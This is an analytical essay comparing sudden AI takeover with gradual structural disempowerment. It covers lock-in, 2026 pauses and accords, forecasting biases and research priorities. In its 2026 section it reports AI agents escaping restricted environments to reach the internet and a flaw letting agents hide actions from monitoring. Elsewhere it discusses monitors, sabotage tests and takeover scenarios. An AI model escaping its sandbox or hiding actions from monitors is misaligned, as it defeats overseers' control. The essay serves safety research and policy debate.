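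Like Shulman, Davidson expects faster agreement on AI because few people would have to reach it and truthful AI advisers could warn them. He adds that the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies will deal with one another repeatedly. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier to sustain because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. One of the Kulveit paper's co-authors replied in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even fully aligned personal AI representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. An adviser might explain the danger perfectly and still have to tell its owner that acting alone would leave them worse off and achieve nothing.

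Resilience also needs the cooperation of many more people than Davidson's few dozen. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say it requires Congress to legislate and provide money, agencies to work together, and schools, hospitals and power companies to strengthen their defences. They call the American record on this "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulated procedures and vetoes. When they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures both sides of the debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. This is a serious problem for their argument, because their preferred remedy depends on the kind of policymaking they think the United States does badly.

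Acting also gets harder as people come to rely on AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that officials may not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. A hospital that replaced its clerks last year could probably hire them back. After twenty years, the clerks would have retired, nobody would have trained successors, and people might no longer be able to follow the hospital's procedures without software. Switching the system off would then disrupt patients' care immediately, while the benefit would be distant and uncertain.

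Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think that if a person must approve every AI decision, either the approval becomes a formality or a less safe competitor wins, which is close to what Critch says about boards that stop holding meetings. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and designs that let people undo a system's actions. They expect market forces to favour such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible for mistakes that cost the company money, but much less so for a harm like the exhaust from leaded petrol, which cost the sellers nothing.

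### Lock-in

All of these earlier harms could still be corrected late. The United States could ban leaded petrol for road vehicles after more than 70 years because lead hadn't taken away anyone's vote or the government's power to pass laws. The main reply to the correction objection is that AI could weaken strikes, taxes and the other means of correction while the harm grows. People who get their news and advice from AI would also rely on it for the facts they need to judge it. Votes might remain effective longest, but a new government would still need officials who could run things differently.

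If people lose leverage in this way, each later step takes longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that people's leverage halves every ten years and that correction becomes impossible in year 20, when a quarter of it remains. They notice the harm in year 8. At full leverage, they would need five more years to agree and four to act, so they would finish in year 17. But suppose the time each of those two steps takes is inversely proportional to the leverage people have when it begins, so that half the leverage doubles the time. They would then agree in about year 17 and finish in year 29, nine years too late. If they had noticed the harm in year 4, they would have finished in year 19, one year before correction became impossible.

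In this example, a four-year delay in noticing the harm eventually becomes a delay of more than ten years. That counts against Davidson's advice to wait, at least for work on detection. His advice makes more sense for designing remedies, since nobody yet knows which institutions will need them.

The example also assumes that leverage falls steadily, but people might resist early. If large numbers of office workers lost their jobs, they would still have votes, savings and former colleagues with jobs, and they would probably use these to resist. Political parties would compete for their support while ordinary voters still mattered to the economy.

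Davidson gives a further reason why the process might not last long enough to reach lock-in. The process is most distinctive when AI systems are somewhat misaligned but not hostile, and he doubts that such a state would be stable. Companies would have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. Fairly well-aligned systems would help to align the next generation, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, and the danger would then become an ordinary takeover. He allows that partial misalignment could persist if society learned to make AI truthful but chose not to. The leaded petrol case makes that exception look important, because the fuel's makers could have sold alternatives and preferred not to.

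Nobody has a good estimate of when lock-in would come, or how much influence people could lose and still recover. Delays of 12 to 48 years, like those in the past, would leave time for correction if lock-in were a century away, but not if it came in ten years.

### The responses of 2026

Events in 2026 showed that AI companies and governments can react within weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

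In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

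The pauses are a small exception to the uninterrupted progress that gradual scenarios assume, according to *Why do we need social singularity?*, because eleven days is very little in a process that might take decades. OpenAI also gave up little of its position in such a short pause, so it doesn't show whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued. The pause also left open whether the new defences were adequate. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

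Anthropic's policy change in February is more direct evidence about long pauses. The company had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its pauses in the summer show that it will still sometimes stop, but the new condition makes a pause depend on what rivals are doing, as the competition reading would predict. The pledge no longer applies in a close race, where safety is under the most pressure. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its speed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. A coordinated slowdown would remove the penalty for stopping first, but achieving one takes more than agreement that it is desirable.

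Governments have mostly asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord isn't legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't say who the auditors will be or what they must test.

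After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies in the accord had now agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord still has no penalty for missing these deadlines. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported around the time of the signing that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), published a month later, says that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

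Existing law may work faster than new law. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies and is expected to compel testimony and documents. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold the companies responsible for wrongdoing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. States have been more willing to legislate than the federal government. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

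Most of the restraint in 2026 followed sudden incidents. The RAISE Act is an exception because New York finished it before the summer's break-ins, but it too mainly addresses severe and identifiable harm. The Hugging Face attack had a known date, a victim that could detect the break-in, and tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. OpenAI knew what to fix and could check whether the fix worked. A gradual loss of influence would provide none of this, and a company could not stop it with an 11-day pause.

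The new checks would probably miss it too. The accord calls for companies to monitor for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they shouldn't. The FTC is looking for deceptive practices and risks to consumers. A company could pass every audit while its customers replaced their last human managers, because its models would be doing what the customers wanted. The Super Intelligence Force could address this in its report, since its remit covers AI risks in general and it plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

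Diffuse harms sometimes prompt action without a disaster. Congress passed meat inspection laws in 1906 after the novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public by describing conditions that had existed for years. A slow process can also cause sudden shocks, as the build-up of private derivatives did in 2008. Kasirzadeh's account includes such shocks, but the one that finally got a government's attention might be one that society couldn't survive. In Kulveit's account, there might never be a shock.

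## Biases in comparing sudden takeover with diffuse harm

A harm that never produces a shock is also hard to quantify. Some critics conclude that structural risk is too diffuse to estimate and that claims about its size deserve little weight. People who worry about structural risk reply that this difficulty is why others underrate it, since planners and funders pay most attention to dangers that have numerical estimates.

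The reply is a valid objection to treating a missing estimate as zero, but it gives no reason to think structural risk is large. Someone who says that nobody can estimate structural risk can't also claim that it makes up most of the total.

The comparison is difficult partly because structural risk is hard to define as a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says people could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that the boundaries would be vague. It suggests asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Christiano answered a similar question when he guessed how likely takeover would be if nobody tried to avoid it.

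The other part is a lack of data, and estimates of takeover have the same problem. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which considers only misaligned AI agents, points out that nobody should test whether AI causes extinction unless they are already confident that it doesn't. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any danger. Researchers can test parts of a takeover, such as whether a model deceives its overseers, and parts of a structural failure, as in the pricing and fishing simulations. For either catastrophe as a whole, forecasters have to judge how plausible a story is, and psychologists have found several ways such judgements go wrong.

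### What could inflate takeover

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call availability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, gave a median of 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the true count of the second kind can't be smaller, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

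Films and novels have made AI takeover easy to picture, and it also seems to dominate writing about AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, had 241 language models choose the most likely main cause of an AI catastrophe from four options. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which makes them poor evidence about the danger but reasonable evidence of which story is more familiar. Takeover may be more familiar because writers have better arguments for it, though. The models also had to choose a single cause, so their answers couldn't show when a race contributes to the release of a rogue system.

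Familiarity can also favour diffuse harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th of 24 risks when all the experts picked their top three concerns. Experts rated severity only for risks they specialised in, and the same risk ranked 20th on that measure. The study suggests that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about.

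The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

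Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the event was more specific.

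Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so no individual forecaster broke the rule. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a possible cause that the others had overlooked, in which case the others' estimate was too low. The experiment may therefore show that people underrate outcomes described without a cause, as well as that they overrate detailed stories.

The size of the effect also depends on the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda experiment and found that mild incentives significantly reduced the error. They also found that it fell dramatically when people could consult others, particularly in groups of three, and they doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. In one version of the original experiments, only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the mistake. AI forecasters often know some statistics and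 discuss their estimates in public, which should help, but they can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this research to predictions about the future in *Burdensome Details*. He warned that futurists could make detailed forecasts sound plausible even though each added detail makes them less probable.

A takeover story might have five steps: a developer builds a system capable of seizing power, the system has goals that nobody intended, the developer fails to notice, the system tries to take control, and people fail to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing may estimate a chance closer to 80%.

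However, the 33% covers only that story, and takeover could happen in other ways. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one happens. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who rely on scenarios overrate outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, relative to equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Structural catastrophe may well be underrated for this reason, since its proponents describe so many routes to it.

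But each route still depends on several steps all happening. In Critch's Production Web, AI has to become able to run companies, automated companies have to outcompete the rest, and they have to start supplying one another without human customers. Governments then have to fail to restrain them, and the companies have to use up what people need to live. If each of these five steps is 80% likely, the chance of all five is also 33%. Critch's retellings give several ways the early steps could happen, but all of them require the last two. Even if the first three steps were certain, the chance would be only 64%. Added details, such as the free houses in his fastest version, make the story more vivid but can only make it less likely.

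People may also prefer explanations that include a culprit. The closest test in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments asked students about a secretive importer who had a smuggling conviction and was under police investigation. Among students given the possibility that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Among those told he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive made the killing seem more likely, even though a killing for one particular reason can't be more likely than a killing for any reason.

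Unlike a market, a rogue AI has a motive in this sense. But both versions included a killer, so the experiment is evidence that people find motives persuasive, rather than evidence that they prefer a culprit to no culprit.

### What could inflate structural risk

A critic can attack a takeover story at a single step. For example, if researchers could reliably detect hidden goals, the five-step story would lose much of its force. A general claim that competition and complexity will end in catastrophe has no specific step to refute. When Davidson argued that people who own capital would keep their economic power, Kulveit could answer that they might lose control of the state or the culture instead. That may be true, but anyone who responds to each objection by moving to another route to catastrophe should say how likely the remaining routes are.

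The category also covers harms as different as high petrol prices, market crashes, unemployment, nuclear war and human extinction. There is good evidence for the milder harms, and grouping extinction with them can make the evidence for extinction risk seem stronger than it is.

It is also easy to call a disaster structural afterwards. Few firms or states lack rivals, so an investigator who looks for competitive pressure will nearly always find some, whatever caused the disaster. Finding it is therefore very weak evidence about the cause.

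Listing the harms separately can also raise the total estimate. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually gets a higher probability. In one of their studies, people estimated a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

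People might have taken such a list as a hint from the experimenter. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, yet the estimates for the ten digits added up to more than 100%. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports a similar effect when people estimate how often things have happened in their own lives.

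Someone who gives structural catastrophe a 5% chance might give 2% each to six kinds of it, which add up to 12%. Support theory also predicts that spelling out the alternatives to an outcome lowers the estimate for that outcome. A questionnaire with six structural harms and one line for takeover would therefore raise the structural estimate and lower the takeover estimate. The longer list might still produce the better estimate if it reminded people of real dangers they had forgotten. Takeover can be divided up too, as Christiano did by separating systems that humans build from systems that AI builds.

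### Surveys that change the wording

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and randomly gave them different versions of some questions. One version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second question is narrower, so its answer should be lower.

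| Wording | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents gave higher answers to the narrower question, as in a smaller 2022 survey. The means in the first two rows differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers.

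The researchers' answers look like a conjunction error that favours loss of control. But people can lose control of AI gradually, so the question wasn't specifically about sudden takeover. Some researchers may also have assumed that people would be unable to control AI and judged only how bad the result would be. Nobody in the survey was asked an equally specific question about competition, and such a question might have raised the estimates just as much.

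Other changes in wording have had larger effects. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. In the next survey, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues also describe a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People who saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower figures.

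A persuasive account of takeover can also sway newcomers to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers may have been responding to good arguments, and no comparison group heard an equally persuasive talk about gradual disempowerment.

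Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people equally detailed descriptions of takeover and structural catastrophe and compares their answers. The net direction of the bias is therefore unknown.

### A fairer comparison

Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply by randomly giving forecasters one of four descriptions: a takeover in one sentence, a takeover in five steps, or a structural catastrophe at either length. The results would show whether detail raises estimates for one kind of catastrophe more than the other. Asking how many of 1,000 possible futures end this way would also help, because Tversky and Koehler found that dividing up an event distorts frequency judgements less than probability judgements.

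All four descriptions would need the same deadline and the same threshold for severity. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the 272 experts in the study gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That threshold favours structural harms, because a market crash could pass it without threatening anyone's survival. But the five-year deadline is too short for most gradual harms.

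Forecasters should also say in advance which observations would change their estimates. For takeover, testers could measure how often models hide forbidden actions from a monitor, and how often the monitor catches sabotage the testers planted. The takeover estimate should fall if more capable models hide forbidden actions less often, unless they have merely learned to recognise tests.

Four measurements could do the same for structural risk:

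| Indicator | Measurement | Result that would raise the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Plant faulty AI recommendations in firms and agencies, and count how many the responsible person stops | People stop fewer each year | Staff may be more careful if they expect a test |
| Reversibility | Have hospitals, banks and tax offices practise working without AI once a year | Restoring basic services takes longer each year | A drill may leave out the hardest tasks |
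| Households' share of the economy | Use national accounts to find how much of total output goes to households, including public services | The share falls for many years as automated firms grow | An investment boom has the same effect |
| Competitive pressure | Compare the length of developers' safety tests just after a rival's release with their length at other times | Tests are shorter after a rival's release | Developers may time releases together for other reasons |

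The last indicator bears mainly on the competition reading, while the other three bear on the no-culprit reading as well.

Suppose a forecaster gives structural catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks recovery times in the drills are 80% likely to lengthen if the world is heading for such a catastrophe and 40% likely if it isn't. Longer recovery times would then raise the estimate to about 18%, and stable or shorter ones would lower it to about 4%. The 80% and 40% are guesses too, but a forecaster who had published them before the drills couldn't treat both results as confirmation.

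## What to work on if the case holds

Someone choosing a project to reduce AI catastrophe risk needs to know how much one more grant or year of work would lower the total risk. Work on structural causes may not lower it the most, even if those causes account for most of the risk. Suppose structural causes make up 60% of the risk and misalignment makes up the other 40%. A grant that removes 0.1% of the structural risk lowers the total by 0.06%. If the same grant would remove 0.3% of the misalignment risk, it would lower the total by 0.12%. The structural grant would have to remove 0.2% of the structural risk to match that.

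A funder who asks how a grant changes total risk also doesn't need a rule for attributing each catastrophe to a single cause. If a catastrophe requires both a race and a misaligned system, work on either could prevent it.

How much one more person helps depends partly on how many people already work in the field. Suppose, as a rough rule, that each doubling of a field's staff brings the same gain. One more person in a field of 60 then achieves ten times as much as one more in a field of 600. Suppose also that 60 people work on structural causes and 600 on misalignment, and that these account for 60% and 40% of the risk, as in the split above. For one more person to be equally useful in either field, doubling the alignment field would have to remove a proportion of misalignment risk 15 times as large as the proportion of structural risk that doubling the structural field would remove. That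 could be true, since some fields are small because nobody knows how to make progress in them.

### Research on cooperation and collective choice

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas of AI research out of 10 for how much they help to prevent existential catastrophe and how neglected they are. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Five of them show where he differs from most alignment researchers:

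| Area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect he expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make people and institutions answerable for what their AI systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Find out how a system reaches its outputs | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Turn many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train AI systems by trial and error among other systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
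| Preference learning | Teach a system what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch expects this research to work by influencing what governments require. Governments rarely require something that companies can call impossible. If a method for making AI accountable is ten years away, companies can dismiss demands for it, but doing so is harder if researchers have already published a rough version.

Critch thinks social choice matters because society will need it after alignment succeeds. He expects companies to sell AI that serves each buyer well and millions of people and firms to use it, making events too fast and complicated for anyone to follow. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms to account on everyone's behalf, and someone would first have to work out how to combine what everyone wants. Critch thinks it would be "a terrible idea" to leave that question to future AI systems,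 since people who hadn't studied it couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable.

The evidence for this route is mostly analogy. Critch points out that drug companies need permission to make viruses and must accept outside audits, whereas an AI company could develop almost anything in private. Koen Holtman, a reader who had worked for a medical equipment maker, used a similar comparison against him. In that industry, the regulator audits a record of every development step and can keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without new computer science, so he doubted that a lack of research was holding regulation back. Another reader, Daniel Filan, warned that regulation often protects established companies from new competitors, and said researchers should support only the demands that deserve it.

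The low score for multi-agent training is surprising, given how much Critch worries about interacting systems. He expected companies to use most of this research to run fleets of machines. Even the best of it, which helps separately trained systems cooperate when their goals conflict, could let machines cooperate in ways that exclude people. The Hugging Face incident supports his concern, since OpenAI's agents did harm by cooperating well. Even so, in 2021 he listed multi-agent training among the areas that deserved more attention from people worried about extinction. There, he wanted to prevent a failure in which company boards cannot agree to keep supervising their AI executives. Research that helps people reach and enforce such an agreement seems safer than research that helps any two machines make a deal, though the same technique may do both.

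### Industries that serve people

By 2024 Critch had shifted most of his time to business. He wants industries such as health care, farming and education to gain enough from AI to become a powerful lobby for keeping people alive. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he describes the aim as regulatory capture by humanity, where people are the special interest group and machines are everyone else.

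Critch prefers health care partly because it is unlikely to alarm a rival power. China would worry less about an American lead in medicine than in weapons, or in education and entertainment, which can carry propaganda. Developers of medical AI also have to work out how an AI can look after people while respecting their consent. Critch has a stake in the argument because he co-founded HealthcareAgents.com with Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay. He still spends one to one and a half days a week on keeping AI under control.

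Good evidence shows that industries defend themselves politically, as tobacco companies did for decades. Critch adds that the release of GPT-4 did more to make policymakers take advanced AI seriously than all earlier reports and arguments combined. He may be right, but successful products also draw money and rivals into AI, which increases the pressure he wants to relieve.

The plan's weak point is that a health company needs its patients alive and able to pay, or someone willing to pay for them, but doesn't need them to have jobs, votes or any say over the economy. It could also replace its own doctors and managers with AI as readily as a mining company would. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares people in a fully automated economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. A farm also has a commercial interest in keeping its animals alive.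 Health care might therefore help to prevent extinction while doing little about disempowerment, and if people lost their incomes, the industry would lose customers and shrink.

### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and his co-authors propose starting with measurement. They would add AI as a third category in national accounts, which now divide income between labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, how much of popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. A government could start collecting much of this now, but the data would protect people only if somebody acted on it. Some of the measures would also be hard to interpret. An increase in legal complexity, for example, may not be due to AI, because laws were growing longer before AI could draft them.

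Their next group of proposals would limit AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. The paper acknowledges that each limit gives up some of the value AI could produce, and that the more it gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least power. The paper therefore presents such limits mostly as stopgaps.

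A third group of reforms would give people more influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. The paper warns that repairing one institution can put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone, people no longer depend on employers, but the state gains economic leverage over them. Giving voters more direct control of the state also gives more control to whoever shapes their opinions. None of these reforms has been tried under anything like full automation, and Kulveit and his co-authors say that nobody yet has a convincing picture of the society they should lead to.

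### Governance research and binding limits

Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI governance needed a broad set of projects because nobody knew which dangers would matter most. He compared distant causes of risk to smoking, where a policy that persuades people to stop may save more lives than better chemotherapy.

He also guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from training people, giving them authority and putting them in contact with decision-makers, rather than from its findings. His example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard to anticipate an arms race, but nobody could have drafted a workable treaty so far ahead. The most serious American plan depended on scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer who knew the subject and took part in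 the discussions.

But that plan failed. Dafoe partly blames the man who presented it, and Soviet and American aims may have been too far apart for any adviser to reconcile. So the example supports having experts ready, but it also suggests they may achieve little. Another problem with the 80% figure is that a field could produce few useful findings for years and still claim to be building capacity.

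Binding limits on racing are the most direct remedy for competition. Every developer would have to meet the same safety standard or stop at the same point, and inspectors would check that they did. Critch's preferred version would prohibit fully automated AI research without restricting most other uses of AI.

The 2013 race model gives a rough estimate of how good inspectors would have to be. Take two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, with e = 1 and µ = 1. If both maintain total safety, each expects a payoff of 1/2. A team that secretly lowers its safety to s wins with probability 1 − s²/2, and its AI then works with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2). This reaches a maximum of about 0.54 at s ≈ 0.82. If inspectors disqualify any team they catch, a chance of about 8% of being caught is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating.

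That low figure depends on the teams agreeing about the danger. A team that thinks precautions are useless would drop them all and expect a certain win, with a payoff of 1. Only at least a 50% chance of being caught would deter it. Work that brings governments closer to a shared estimate of the risk could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspection would.

Inspection can also add to the danger, because in the model the risk can rise when teams learn how capable their rivals are. Inspectors would do better to confirm that a developer had taken its precautions without revealing how far ahead it was. Whether they can is partly a technical question. The limits could also fail in simpler ways: someone could hide data centres, falling costs could put dangerous systems within reach of small groups, or the agreement could have no penalties, like the 2026 accord.

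### The advice to work on alignment instead

In the 2021 discussion of the Production Web, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah both judged single-system alignment the better choice for additional technical work. Christiano argued that AI may end up very competently doing things nobody wants, and that developers will build fewer such systems if they can control what their systems are trying to do. He agreed that improving institutions is among the most important things anyone could do, but he thought people should do it directly and doubted that computer scientists were the best people for it.

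Carl Shulman doubted that research on multi-agent training would help much, because aligned systems could do that research themselves once they were capable enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. His argument counts against Critch's technical agenda but favours treaties and governance research, which have to succeed before such systems exist.

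Another participant gave a reason not to delay even the technical work. Cooperation research produces simulations and other tests of how AI systems behave in a conflict. Leaders would need these before handing over any decisions, so that they don't overrate AI's skill at dealing with a hostile state.

Critch also disputed how much reliability research improves safety. He thinks companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so faster progress mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thinks they weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 5 to 6, the company can release the system with a speed of 4, and customers get a safer product. If the company instead releases the system as soon as reliability reaches 5, whatever its speed, the same research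 gives customers the old level of safety sooner.

Christiano pointed out that the companies in the Production Web scenario choose less reliably aligned AI because it is more capable, which fits his account better than Critch's. Critch answered that companies do require a minimum level of reliability, but only enough for a system to benefit its owner, which may be too little to protect everyone else. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests suggests that a minimum exists, though we can't tell from one case whether it is high enough. If Critch is right about how companies decide, a rule that raised the minimum would make alignment research more valuable, because developers would have to use the results to make their products safer.

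### Whether structural work is still neglected

Critch's main reply in 2021 was that how to get many people and many systems to get along was a neglected research problem. He wasn't asking Christiano to change jobs, but he thought a new researcher would add more by working on it, because companies worth trillions of dollars would pay to make their systems do what they wanted. He expected researchers concerned with extinction to go on neglecting the problem for another three to five years, until 2026 at the latest.

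*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. The non-technical share had risen from 25% to 45%, so it is no longer true that nearly everybody works on alignment.

The figure of 500 is probably too high. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an employee of one of the organisations wrote that the analysis counts 25 staff there, of whom perhaps a quarter work on questions specific to advanced AI. If the proportion were the same at every organisation, which is unlikely, the total would be 125 and the non-technical share would be 17%, lower than the uncorrected share for 2022. Much non-technical work also has little to do with competition or disempowerment. A campaign for tighter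 controls on biological weapons, for example, aims to prevent misuse.

No one seems to have counted the people doing the technical work Critch had in mind. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links, with roughly two hours' work on each entry. It has a new section for research that starts from many agents, which suggests the topic has grown enough to need one. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes institutions for AI agents among its research priorities, and its companion report on managing the risks of agents makes "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles. But listing a topic as a priority doesn't mean the work is funded, and none of these documents shows how many people do it.

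Critch's argument is therefore weaker for AI governance in general than it was in 2021, but it may still hold for narrower subjects. He now says that loss of control over AI is no longer neglected, but that the fate of human industries after AGI is neglected. The claim about industries is plausible, since the proposals for measuring human influence are recent and mostly untried, but the headcounts neither confirm it nor rule it out.

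### Work that helps on either view

Some projects are worth doing whichever side is right. Interpretability is one of Critch's two highest-scoring areas, and alignment researchers want it too, because it could reveal a system's hidden aims. Tests on large groups of agents would help whether the danger came from their shared training or from how they affect one another. Better monitoring might have caught OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face, whether the cause is called misalignment or structure. Singapore AISI's priorities include monitoring and incident response. Making alignment easier would also help, because a careful developer would then lose less ground to a careless one.

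Dafoe noted that safety research and managing competition can partly substitute for each other. Less competitive pressure gives engineers more time, and a race does less damage when safety is easier to achieve. The two can also support each other, as when technical work on verification makes a treaty possible. That is a reason to fund some of both while nobody knows which will succeed.

The hardest trade-off concerns the number of developers. A government could end a race by merging its AI companies into one project, and two governments could do the same by treaty. In the two-team race above, without inspectors, a merger would remove a 50% chance of disaster. But where skill matters much more and the teams are less hostile, the risk in the model is only about 2%, so a merger would make people safer only if it raised the chance of abuse by less than about two percentage points. Whoever ran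 the sole project would have no competitor to check them, and Davidson considers extreme concentration of power far more likely than gradual disempowerment.

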